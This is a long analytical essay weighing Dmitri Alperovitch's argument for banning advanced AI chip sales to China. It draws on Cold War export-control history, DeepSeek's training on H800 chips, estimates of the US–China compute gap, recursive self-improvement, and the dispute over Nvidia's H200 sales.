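# Dmitri Alperovitch's case for strict AI chip export controls against China

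## Who Alperovitch is and why he sees a second Cold War

Dmitri Alperovitch is a cybersecurity entrepreneur and foreign-policy advocate in Washington who wants the United States to stop selling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. He co-founded CrowdStrike, one of the world's largest cybersecurity firms, and is executive chairman of Silverado Policy Accelerator, a non-profit geopolitical think tank. He relies on export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a government licence for it. He considers these controls so important because he believes that the United States and China are already in a cold war, and that computing power will decide which of them leads in AI. "We are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher," he told a House committee in April 2026, in the *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026). At the same hearing,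 according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), he compared supplying China with the best chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race."

### From Operation Aurora to Silverado

Alperovitch grew up in the Soviet Union and left Russia in 1994, aged 13. His view of China dates from January 2010, when he was working at a cybersecurity company and Google called him about a break-in. Google suspected that the same intruders had hit dozens of other firms, he recalled in April 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch*. The investigation, which he named Operation Aurora, led to the Chinese government, whose hackers were stealing intellectual property from companies across the American economy and getting into the Gmail accounts of Tibetan activists. Further investigations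 followed, and by 2011 he was calling the thefts the greatest transfer of wealth in history.

Alperovitch was frustrated that officials in Washington weren't more alarmed by Chinese theft. When he briefed national security staff in the White House Situation Room in 2011, one official told him that as long as the Chinese kept stealing, they could not innovate. Alperovitch thought this was condescending and historically wrong. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, which helped Moscow build an atomic bomb quickly, and Soviet physicists then built a hydrogen bomb to their own design. He says China has taken the same path in batteries and telecommunications. The example is a good one, but it also weakens his case for export controls. If a rival can go from theft to invention by itself, denying it technology delays it and perhaps does little else, so the case depends on how much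 that delay matters.

He later co-founded CrowdStrike and served as its chief technology officer. He has also advised the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. By mid-2024 he had been running Silverado for four years. That year he and the journalist Garrett Graff published *World on the Brink*, which sets out the wider strategy behind his position on chips.

### The chips and the rules

No country makes an advanced chip alone. American companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI chips, using software from other American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. A factory then prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), as well as older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan supplies many of the chemicals and some of the other equipment. Most of the factories that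 can do this work are in Taiwan, which by Alperovitch's figures makes over 90% of advanced chips and 40% of all chips. American technology is used at nearly every stage. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes the analyst Emily Kilcrease as observing that virtually no chip anywhere is made without some American tool or design software. Washington uses this reliance on American technology through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology.

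In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and of AI chips above a performance threshold. The restrictions covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a slightly altered H100 that was, as Alperovitch puts it, "one inch below" the threshold, and Chinese firms bought it in quantity for about a year. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to close that gap. It also required licences for 43 more countries to stop Chinese subsidiaries and middlemen abroad from buying what firms in China could not. BIS also added several dozen technologies and materials for making advanced chips to the control list, and claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced lithography machines with even a tiny fraction of American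 content.

### The argument of *World on the Brink*

Alperovitch says that what he calls Cold War II began in 2014 at the latest. He says he began the book expecting it to differ a good deal from the first Cold War and finished thinking the two were almost the same. China and the United States compete for influence on every continent. Both are building up conventional forces, and China has about 600 nuclear warheads, double the number it had a decade or so ago. The two countries are also racing to the Moon, scrambling for military bases and fighting a tariff war, and the FBI calls the scale of espionage unprecedented.

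The obvious objection to the comparison is that the West trades far more with China than it did with the Soviet Union. In ChinaTalk's *Cold War II Grand Strategy* in 2024, Alperovitch replied that interdependence with China is falling as both sides reduce their exposure. He also said people forget how much the West traded with the Soviets. It lent heavily to the Warsaw Pact countries and sold Moscow the technology that its oil and gas industry relied on, though he concedes that the scale was smaller. The Bulwark's review, *How to Deter a Dragon*, accepts the label "Cold War II" but stresses this difference, arguing that economic entanglement would make even a limited war ruinously expensive for everyone.

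Alperovitch thinks such a war could start in Taiwan. The island sits in the middle of the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Philippines and hems in the Chinese navy. The strait to its west is only about 300 feet deep, too shallow to hide a submarine, but the water off its eastern shore reaches 12,000 feet. He argues that submarine bases on that shore would let China threaten the sea routes to Japan and South Korea and perhaps push the US Navy back to Hawaii. Taiwan's chip factories make it more important, but he points out that General Douglas MacArthur called the island an unsinkable aircraft carrier in 1950, long before the factories existed.

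Alperovitch calls Taiwan the West Berlin of the new Cold War. In the summer of 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Berlin. Then the Berlin Wall went up, and President Kennedy was relieved, because a Soviet leader who was building a wall was not about to invade. Alperovitch believes the détente of the 1970s, with its arms control and diplomacy, could not have happened while Berlin might have set off a war at any time. He wants a deterrent in the Taiwan Strait strong enough that Beijing gives up on invasion, after which the rivalry with China could also become safer.

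Alperovitch puts the window for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 2028 to 2032. It starts after Xi Jinping secures another term, which he expects in 2027. He thinks Xi will hope to have ended China's need for Taiwanese chips by then. This is also why he doesn't believe in the "silicon shield", the idea that China will never attack for fear of destroying the factories it depends on. He argues that Xi has repeatedly put security ahead of prosperity, for instance when he cracked down on China's own technology companies.

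Alperovitch is more optimistic than this suggests, because he thinks China is weaker than it looks. China's boom depended on workers, capital, imported resources and willing trading partners, and he thinks all four are running out. The population is shrinking, local governments are deep in debt, the resources arrive over sea lanes that the US Navy controls, and even friendly countries such as Russia are putting tariffs on Chinese cars. Taking Taiwan would also be extraordinarily hard. American planners who considered invading the island in 1944 wanted 300,000 troops, twice the number they used at Normandy, and China has not fought a war since 1979. He goes too far when he says China's economy, a quarter smaller than America's and growing at single-digit rates, mathematically cannot catch up unless something dramatic happens. An economy of that size growing two percentage points a year faster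 than America's would catch up in about 15 years. The military point is stronger, and it explains why he values delay so highly, because if time is on America's side, its main task is to get through the dangerous years without a war.

Alperovitch accepts most, but not all, of the Cold War policy of containment, because he doesn't expect the contest with China to end. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised containment, expected the Soviet system to collapse if the West outlasted it. Alperovitch notes that it did collapse, yet Russia is still a threat. He thinks a nationalist China without the Communist Party would want Taiwan just as much. So he rejects regime change and is willing to coexist with the Party for decades or longer. He wants to keep China inside the first island chain and prevent it from ever becoming richer or more powerful than the United States.

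### Dependence as a threat

Alperovitch still does not want a full break with China. The two countries trade about $600 billion a year, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that American allies would not follow Washington "over that cliff". He considers much of the trade harmless, including toys, the product for which Americans rely most on China. He worries about critical minerals, where China does up to 90% of the processing, and about legacy chips, the older and simpler kind found in almost all electronics. He thinks Washington has neglected legacy chips while focusing on the most advanced ones.

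Alperovitch wants the United States to stop depending on China for anything strategic while keeping China dependent on American AI and semiconductors. Washington could then threaten to cut off the supply and "ruin your economy" if Beijing invades Taiwan.

The threat to cut off American technology fits badly with Alperovitch's account of Xi. If Xi cares too little about economic damage to be deterred by the loss of Taiwan's factories, the loss of American technology should not deter him either. Alperovitch could reply that AI and chips contribute to military power, which Xi does care about. But the threat weakens as China builds its own, and Alperovitch expects Xi to time an invasion for once it can make them. The threat is also limited if Washington already refuses to sell China advanced AI chips, because it could then cut off only the remaining trade in equipment, software and lesser chips.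 In December 2025 Alperovitch dismissed as ridiculous Nvidia's claim that chip sales would make China dependent on American technology. He may be right, but that makes denying China technology, which slows it down whether or not it invades, a much clearer part of his case than using technology as leverage.

### Two reviews, two complaints

Reviewers criticized the book from opposite sides. Peter Harris, a political scientist writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, thinks Alperovitch asks for too much. The book's strategy has four parts: outgrow China economically while restricting its access to technology, rearm, tighten alliances, and avoid distractions in Europe and the Middle East. Harris notes that Alperovitch says America cannot be the world's policeman, then in the next paragraph tells it to win the peace, the economic competition and the technological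 race, and to win over allies. He doesn't see how a country could do all that without overextending itself. He also can't tell what end to the rivalry Alperovitch would accept, and he thinks Alperovitch's comparison of Taiwan to Berlin leaves out scholarship that warns against exaggerating Taiwan's importance.

The Bulwark's reviewer thinks Alperovitch asks for too little. The reviewer agrees with him about China and Taiwan but blames American retreat for the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and so thinks shifting more effort towards Asia would lead to more wars. The reviewer is especially scornful of Alperovitch's claim that Russia has "already lost" in Ukraine, given that Russia's economy was growing and its military spending was at a record high.

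Alperovitch would answer the Bulwark's complaint by saying that limited US forces have already settled the choice. The United States cannot fight on two fronts, most of its forces in Europe would leave for the Pacific if war came there, and Europeans had better prepare. In 2025, a year after the book, he said the end state is "a continued fight", with luck not a shooting one. That answers Harris's question but adds to Harris's worry about overextension, since the effort now has no end date. Alperovitch also argues that Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would accommodate Beijing if China took Taiwan, much as Central Asia accommodates Moscow. That analogy is his main evidence for the prediction, but Japan is far richer than Kazakhstan and has capable armed forces, and it might just as easily respond by arming itself further.

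Neither reviewer objects to his technology controls. For those, the test is the history that he himself appeals to.

### The computers America did sell to the Soviets

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Alperovitch compared the decision to letting Moscow buy American supercomputers in the 1970s, and said, "No one even considered doing that."

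Americans debated for years whether to let Control Data, a US computer manufacturer, sell Moscow its Cyber 76, a $13 million machine that counted as a supercomputer at the time. Costick (1977), writing for the Heritage Foundation in June 1977, described an "ongoing controversy" in government, the media and industry over selling the Soviets one of the world's most advanced computers. Time reported that the Soviets had been trying to buy it for three years. Its stated purpose was to run a UN-sponsored weather-forecasting system. Control Data promised that its own technicians would tend the computer and that the machine would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. Defense Department scientists objected because the Pentagon was using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and track Soviet submarines. President Carter at first favoured the sale but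 then had second thoughts, and his administration refused the licence in 1977.

The United States did allow sales of smaller computers to the Soviet Union. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (2023), by Captain Bryan Leese, a US Navy officer and historian, describes the policy behind these sales. A March 1974 directive from the Nixon administration raised the processing speed at which a computer needed a special export licence. In return, it tightened the checks after the sale. Western inspectors living in the Soviet Union could reduce a computer's power on site if it exceeded the agreed level. That October, an export review board asked the Pentagon to study safeguards for several large computers that American firms hoped to sell there. The Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975) covers the last of these, an IBM system for the Soviet state travel agency.

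*Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts Western computer sales to the country between 1972 and 1977 at $150.1 million, including $44.1 million from the United States. It adds that several industry experts thought these figures too low. The buyers included the airline Aeroflot, truck and car factories, and geologists looking for oil. The Office judged that scientific organisations, particularly in nuclear physics, probably benefited most. That is uncomfortably close to the use that Alperovitch says ruled out such sales. Export controls did keep the most advanced Western computers from the Soviets, who often wanted those machines most.

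So Alperovitch is wrong about what people considered, though largely right about what they finally refused. In the 1970s the United States held back the best machines and licensed lesser ones case by case, with inspections. That is a fair precedent for denying China Nvidia's best chips, but a much weaker one for banning all lesser chips without exception. It also shows that serious officials once thought they could manage the risk of a sale by monitoring the buyer.

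### How well the Western embargo worked

From 1949 to 1994, the United States coordinated these controls with most of its NATO allies and Japan through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was an informal agreement, not a treaty. Members kept a common list of banned goods and could ask one another for exceptions, which they nearly always got. In 1977, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, but American exporters also accounted for roughly half of all approved exceptions, many of them for computers.

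The allies could easily undercut each other. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reported that Carter cancelled the $6.8 million sale of a Sperry Rand computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, in July 1978 after Soviet courts sentenced several dissidents. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm ended up with the contract.

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, drew on this history in 2025 to judge the present controls on China, and were pessimistic. The embargo leaked badly. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to acquire foreign technology, and in 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology that Moscow held. That figure is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because intelligence's share would be high if legal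 sales were mostly closed, even if the total obtained was small. A Defense Department estimate is stronger evidence. It found that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

The allies also did not always cooperate. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg sold the Soviets milling machinery that let them make much quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had previously refused to sell to the Soviets, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling them similar equipment. Washington's attempts to force compliance made cooperation worse. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline, and European governments told those companies to ignore the Americans and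 honour their contracts.

Even so, the Soviets remained behind the West. Lind and Mastanduno attribute this mainly to the Soviet economy, in which factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to innovate, and they cite more favourable assessments of the embargo only with caution. One historian of the trade thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, are more willing to say that it worked, but their archival evidence also points to problems in the Soviet economy. For example, a truck plant, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be bidding against one another for the same IBM computer.

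China has little or none of that handicap. Its companies took in foreign solar and battery technology and went on to dominate both markets, and Lind and Mastanduno suspect that chip scarcity is now pushing its AI firms to innovate faster. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what those firms would have done with all the chips they wanted. On leakage, Alperovitch replies that Washington kept its controls even though the Soviets smuggled in some computers, and that training a leading AI model takes so many chips that a black market will struggle to supply them.

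The allies are the harder problem. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded a tenth of the CoCom members' total, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Alperovitch knows he needs these countries. His book recommends, among other things, to "say yes to friends", and he would use tariffs against them very sparingly. Lind and Mastanduno would go further and keep the list of banned goods short, because they argue that each addition gives an ally another reason to leave. A ban on only the most powerful AI chips would meet that standard fairly easily, but not if it were extended to the older chips and wider trade that some in Congress want to add.

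## His claim that computing power decides the AI race

In his April 2026 testimony, Alperovitch argued that one thing above all limits progress in AI: compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Compute depends on how many chips a country has, how powerful they are and how well they work together. Alperovitch's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Talent, data and money are not what holds China back. Both countries have good researchers and plenty of cash, and large models trained on general data usually beat smaller ones trained on specialised data.
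2. Compute is what holds China back. Its growth has driven "virtually every meaningful improvement in AI over the last decade".
3. At some point AI systems will begin to speed up their own development significantly, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The first country to get there will have a compounding advantage "that may never be closed".
4. The United States controls a chokepoint in the supply of chips, and export controls have so far stopped China from closing the gap.
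5. So Washington should license no advanced AI chips for sale to China.

The third premise makes the argument urgent. Export controls mostly delay China, and a delay of a year or so matters far more if somebody could win the race for good, as his testimony describes. This is a change from his book, which describes a rivalry with no foreseeable end.

He offers two pieces of evidence for the second premise. One is smuggling, including a case in which prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro helped divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers badly want Nvidia's chips, but not that chips are the only thing they lack. The other is that the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has complained about the chip embargo.

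### DeepSeek and the H800

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Alperovitch told the Council on Foreign Relations that this did not prove the export controls had failed, as many people thought, because DeepSeek's own engineers had said they used Nvidia's H800.

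The 2022 rule didn't cover the H800 because it applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's processing power for AI work but cut the speed of its links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, below the limit of 600. Slower links matter because developers split a large model across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. But good engineers can partly compensate, and the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek's did so by streamlining communication between chips. Lennart Heim and his fellow AI policy researcher Huang judge that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Heim later said that officials knew of the mistake within a month and took a year to fix it, according to TBPN's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures*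 (2025).

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a number its engineers repeated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on that many chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million, the source of the famous "$6 million" figure. That total leaves out salaries, data, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the hardware. Heim and Huang note that DeepSeek had previously run a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had 50,000 H800s as well. They think it probably needed that much compute to learn, by trial and error, how to train a model with much less.

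V3 therefore supports Alperovitch's case in one respect, because China's most admired lab did depend on American chips. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, which took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 and performed no better. V3 needed about an eleventh of those hours, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it all comes down to compute. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* replies that such savings make access to large amounts of compute more valuable. Heim and Huang explain that the technique that lets a small lab match last year's best model also lets a large lab build a better one. This is a good answer as long as the large labs can use the same techniques, and DeepSeek publishes many of its own.

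Alperovitch later got the chip wrong, telling ChinaTalk in December 2025 that DeepSeek "was built on H100 chips, which, until recently, were not restricted". The H100 had been restricted since October 2022, and DeepSeek reported using H800s. He may have been thinking of smuggled H100s, which he had said in April that most people believed DeepSeek also had, but those were restricted. The correct version supports his case better. If DeepSeek succeeded with chips that a badly drawn limit allowed, its success is little evidence of what a well-drawn limit would do.

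In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, despite US export controls (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official wouldn't say how the government got this information.

### What DeepSeek's founder said

In his testimony, Alperovitch quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". Alperovitch then says that DeepSeek needs "twice the computing power to achieve the same results" because it can't get the best technology. His footnote cites a January 2025 commentary by Heim, and the words come from an interview Liang gave to a Chinese outlet in July 2024. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* has a full translation.

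Liang did make the remark about the embargo. When the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he answered that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

The remark about "twice the computing power" comes from another part of the interview, where Liang was comparing China's best models with the world's best. He attributed the twofold gap to "model structure and training dynamics". He added that Chinese labs might also need twice as much data and computing power because they used data less efficiently, making the gap fourfold in all. He was describing weaker methods, which better research could fix, and he said that DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps. The testimony presents the need for more computing power as a consequence of the embargo. In the same interview, Liang said that what China lacked for innovation was confidence and the knowledge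 of how to organise talented people, which is nearly the opposite of Alperovitch's first premise.

Liang may have changed his mind since. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (July 2026), Zhang reported on minutes of a meeting with investors, though neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed them. According to the minutes, Liang now traces every difference in talent, models and applications to compute, which supports Alperovitch more strongly than the quotation he used. Also according to the minutes, DeepSeek, which had just raised more than $7 billion, couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all the new money on compute. So money does limit at least one leading Chinese lab, though a shortage of chips presumably raises their price.

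### How big the gap is, and what it buys

Nobody seriously disputes that China has much less compute than the United States. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds that authoritative Chinese commentary admits it. The best physical evidence is in Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from the cooling units, and which chips were probably inside from Huawei's sales. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

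Comparing two sites can mislead because a country might spread its chips over many smaller ones. Estimates of national totals show a smaller but still large gap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would widen the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 the advantage could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mostly on how many chips China makes.

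Losing access to chips would hurt some Chinese companies. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames delays not only on chips but also on new barriers to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder for Chinese labs to distil. If that slows Chinese labs down, the outputs of American models are a second scarce input alongside computing power, and they are a kind of data. Alperovitch seems to recognise this in practice, because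 one of his recommendations to Congress is a crackdown on distillation.

A more basic challenge comes from Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the chips at Horinger, running at 40% of their peak speed, would need about five weeks to do 10^26. In theory, China already has enough chips in one place to train a model with that many operations.

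China lacks the compute for everything else. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies also need chips to serve their customers, which Heim and Huang estimate takes 60–80% of an AI company's compute. They expect export controls to do more harm to a whole industry than to any single training run. This argument is a better version of Alperovitch's second premise than the one he gave Congress.

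The rate at which algorithms improve gives a rough estimate of how far ahead a compute advantage puts a lab. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a lab with a sixth of its rival's compute could match the rival's model a year later, and a lab with a twelfth could do so in about 17 months. Alperovitch in 2025 and the leaked minutes in 2026 both put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, which fits these figures. At the same rate, doubling the compute gap, as Rhodium expects strict enforcement to do, would add less than five months to the lead. The true figure could well be higher, because the calculation assumes that both sides learn of new methods at the same time, and American labs keep many of theirs secret.

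Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chip controls alone will largely fail. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers increasingly improve models without adding compute, and that a country also benefits when its people and businesses adopt AI quickly. Its main example is again DeepSeek, which it says succeeded through better use of memory and synthetic data "rather than access to the most advanced chips". That is only half right, given how close the H800 was to the H100. Chatham House would add limits on who can use advanced models and checks on cloud companies' customers. Alperovitch also wants such checks, so the two disagree more about how much chips can achieve than about policy.

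### Is there a finish line?

If export controls gain a year or two, the value of that time depends on recursive self-improvement. Rhodium describes it as a spectrum. AI labs have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently, while "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. Alperovitch uses a much lower threshold, the point where AI begins to "meaningfully accelerate" its own improvement.

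Google DeepMind's recent statements show how hard it is to tell when a lab has crossed that threshold. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. By Alperovitch's definition, that could mean Google has already crossed the threshold, though it still has close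 competitors.

Compounding alone does not make a lead permanent. If AI in two countries improves at the same percentage rate, the country that is a year behind stays a year behind. The leader pulls away for good only if being ahead keeps making it improve faster and the rival can't copy what it learns. Compute could satisfy the first condition, because if AI systems do the research, a country with twelve times as many chips can run twelve times as many of those systems. But the second condition looks doubtful while Chinese labs can learn from published papers and the outputs of American models.

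Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much such a lead would matter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They argue that the pace at which AI changes the world will depend more on people and organisations than on what models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, the first country to automate AI research would still need years to use the results in its factories, hospitals and army, and its rival could use that time to catch up. Their argument is weaker for uses that need few people and little reorganisation, such as hacking.

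The threshold is the least certain part of Alperovitch's case. It may exist, but he gives Congress no evidence for it and no estimate of when it will come. If the United States doesn't reach it while export controls are holding China back, the controls will have delayed China without deciding the race.

### The military argument

Alperovitch also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a threshold. He told Congress that Chinese law can compel any company operating in China to cooperate with the army and the intelligence services, so a chip sold to any Chinese firm may end up supporting them. He wants a complete ban on selling electronics to companies that he says the Pentagon has designated as military end-users, such as the internet company Tencent. But the document he cites is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which is separate from the Commerce Department's list of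 military end-users and does not itself prohibit exports.

In December 2025 Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that the location of chips matters because Chinese agencies can't put classified data on a public cloud in Malaysia, but they can take chips from private companies in China. He added that American agencies had told him they couldn't get enough chips for their own work.

The power to commandeer chips is a reason for concern, but it also weakens the case for a ban, because a Chinese army with first claim on the country's chips would run short of them long after Chinese start-ups did. Heim and Huang argue that a shortage of compute could seriously hinder uses that need a great deal of it, such as mass surveillance, but would do less to stop applications with a single user. Alperovitch could reply that armies get much of their AI from civilian companies, so holding back the companies eventually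 holds back the army. That is plausible, but the case for a ban then depends on how much export controls slow China's AI industry as a whole.

He wants to slow that industry anyway. He told ChinaTalk that he would "rather kneecap Chinese competitors" in AI and in other industries such as cars and energy. Allies would find it harder to support a ban meant to hurt economic competitors than one meant as a military precaution.

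### Winning the race or slowing it down

The testimony treats self-improving AI as a prize and does not discuss whether people could lose control of such a system, whichever country builds it. Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that he is not an "AI doomer" and that AI matters because of the economic and military power it brings.

Some of his allies on export controls are very worried about losing control of AI. According to Rhodium, Anthropic's position is that if full self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify speed limits on the most advanced AI, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and strict controls are a way to make that happen. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in strict controls.

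Organisations that worry about AI safety don't always use that argument in public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a group best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But when it endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported chips, it cited smuggling, Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, all of which fit Alperovitch's case. The fund estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024.

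The two camps can support the same bills because both want China to have fewer chips. If the controls worked, they would disagree about whether to slow down. Anthropic argues that the United States could use part of a secure lead to develop AI more slowly and carefully. If Alperovitch is right that the first country to cross the threshold may stay ahead permanently, slowing down before crossing it would be a grave mistake.

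## The dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks American companies should compete for Chinese customers, and he lobbied the Trump administration for months to let them. Alperovitch blames him for the decision to sell China the H200 chip. They disagree about whether buying Nvidia's chips would keep China dependent on American technology or help it become independent.

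### What Washington allowed and what China received

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fit under US limits. The US government blocked its sale there in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, as David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports strict controls, recounted in his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). In return for lifting the ban, the government wanted 15% of the revenue, according to CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025).

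President Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December 2025. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). In January 2026 the US government began considering licence applications one by one. It also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

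Beijing then delayed the chips, and none had arrived by April. China let in the first ones, for ByteDance and Tencent, that August, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

In November 2026 Nvidia executive Colette Kress said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She also said it was no longer shipping them but didn't explain why, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt may not last. In August Nvidia had forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), but it then made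 those sales.

The number of chips sold is less certain. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. If Nvidia's sales had included all of those, it would have charged at most $4,000 each, while sellers in mainland China were asking roughly $100,000 a chip for complete servers. So either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold to China, or the 600,000 figure is wrong. One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, which fits the lower estimate better.

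### The case for selling

Nvidia's case starts with its software. Developers program its chips with CUDA, which the company has refined for nearly two decades and which includes libraries of ready-made code. Engineers who know CUDA and whose programs depend on those libraries have a good reason to buy Nvidia chips again. Even CNAS, a Washington think tank that doubts this dependence will last, accepts that developers depend on CUDA to some degree.

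Huang thinks this advantage compounds. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, partly summarised in *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), he argues that the United States gains influence when Chinese developers build on American chips and their models then spread around the world. Chinese labs give many of their models away, so their choice of chip could affect which chips companies elsewhere buy. Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's next model ran best on Huawei's chips. He cites telecommunications as a warning, because American exports in that industry collapsed after Huawei's rise.

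The Washington think tank ITIF also argues, in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, that chip companies need foreign sales to pay for research because the American market alone is too small. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. But the argument is weaker while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, because a ban on Chinese sales then mostly sends the chips to other customers. Nvidia did report a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 ban, presumably because it had made that chip only for China.

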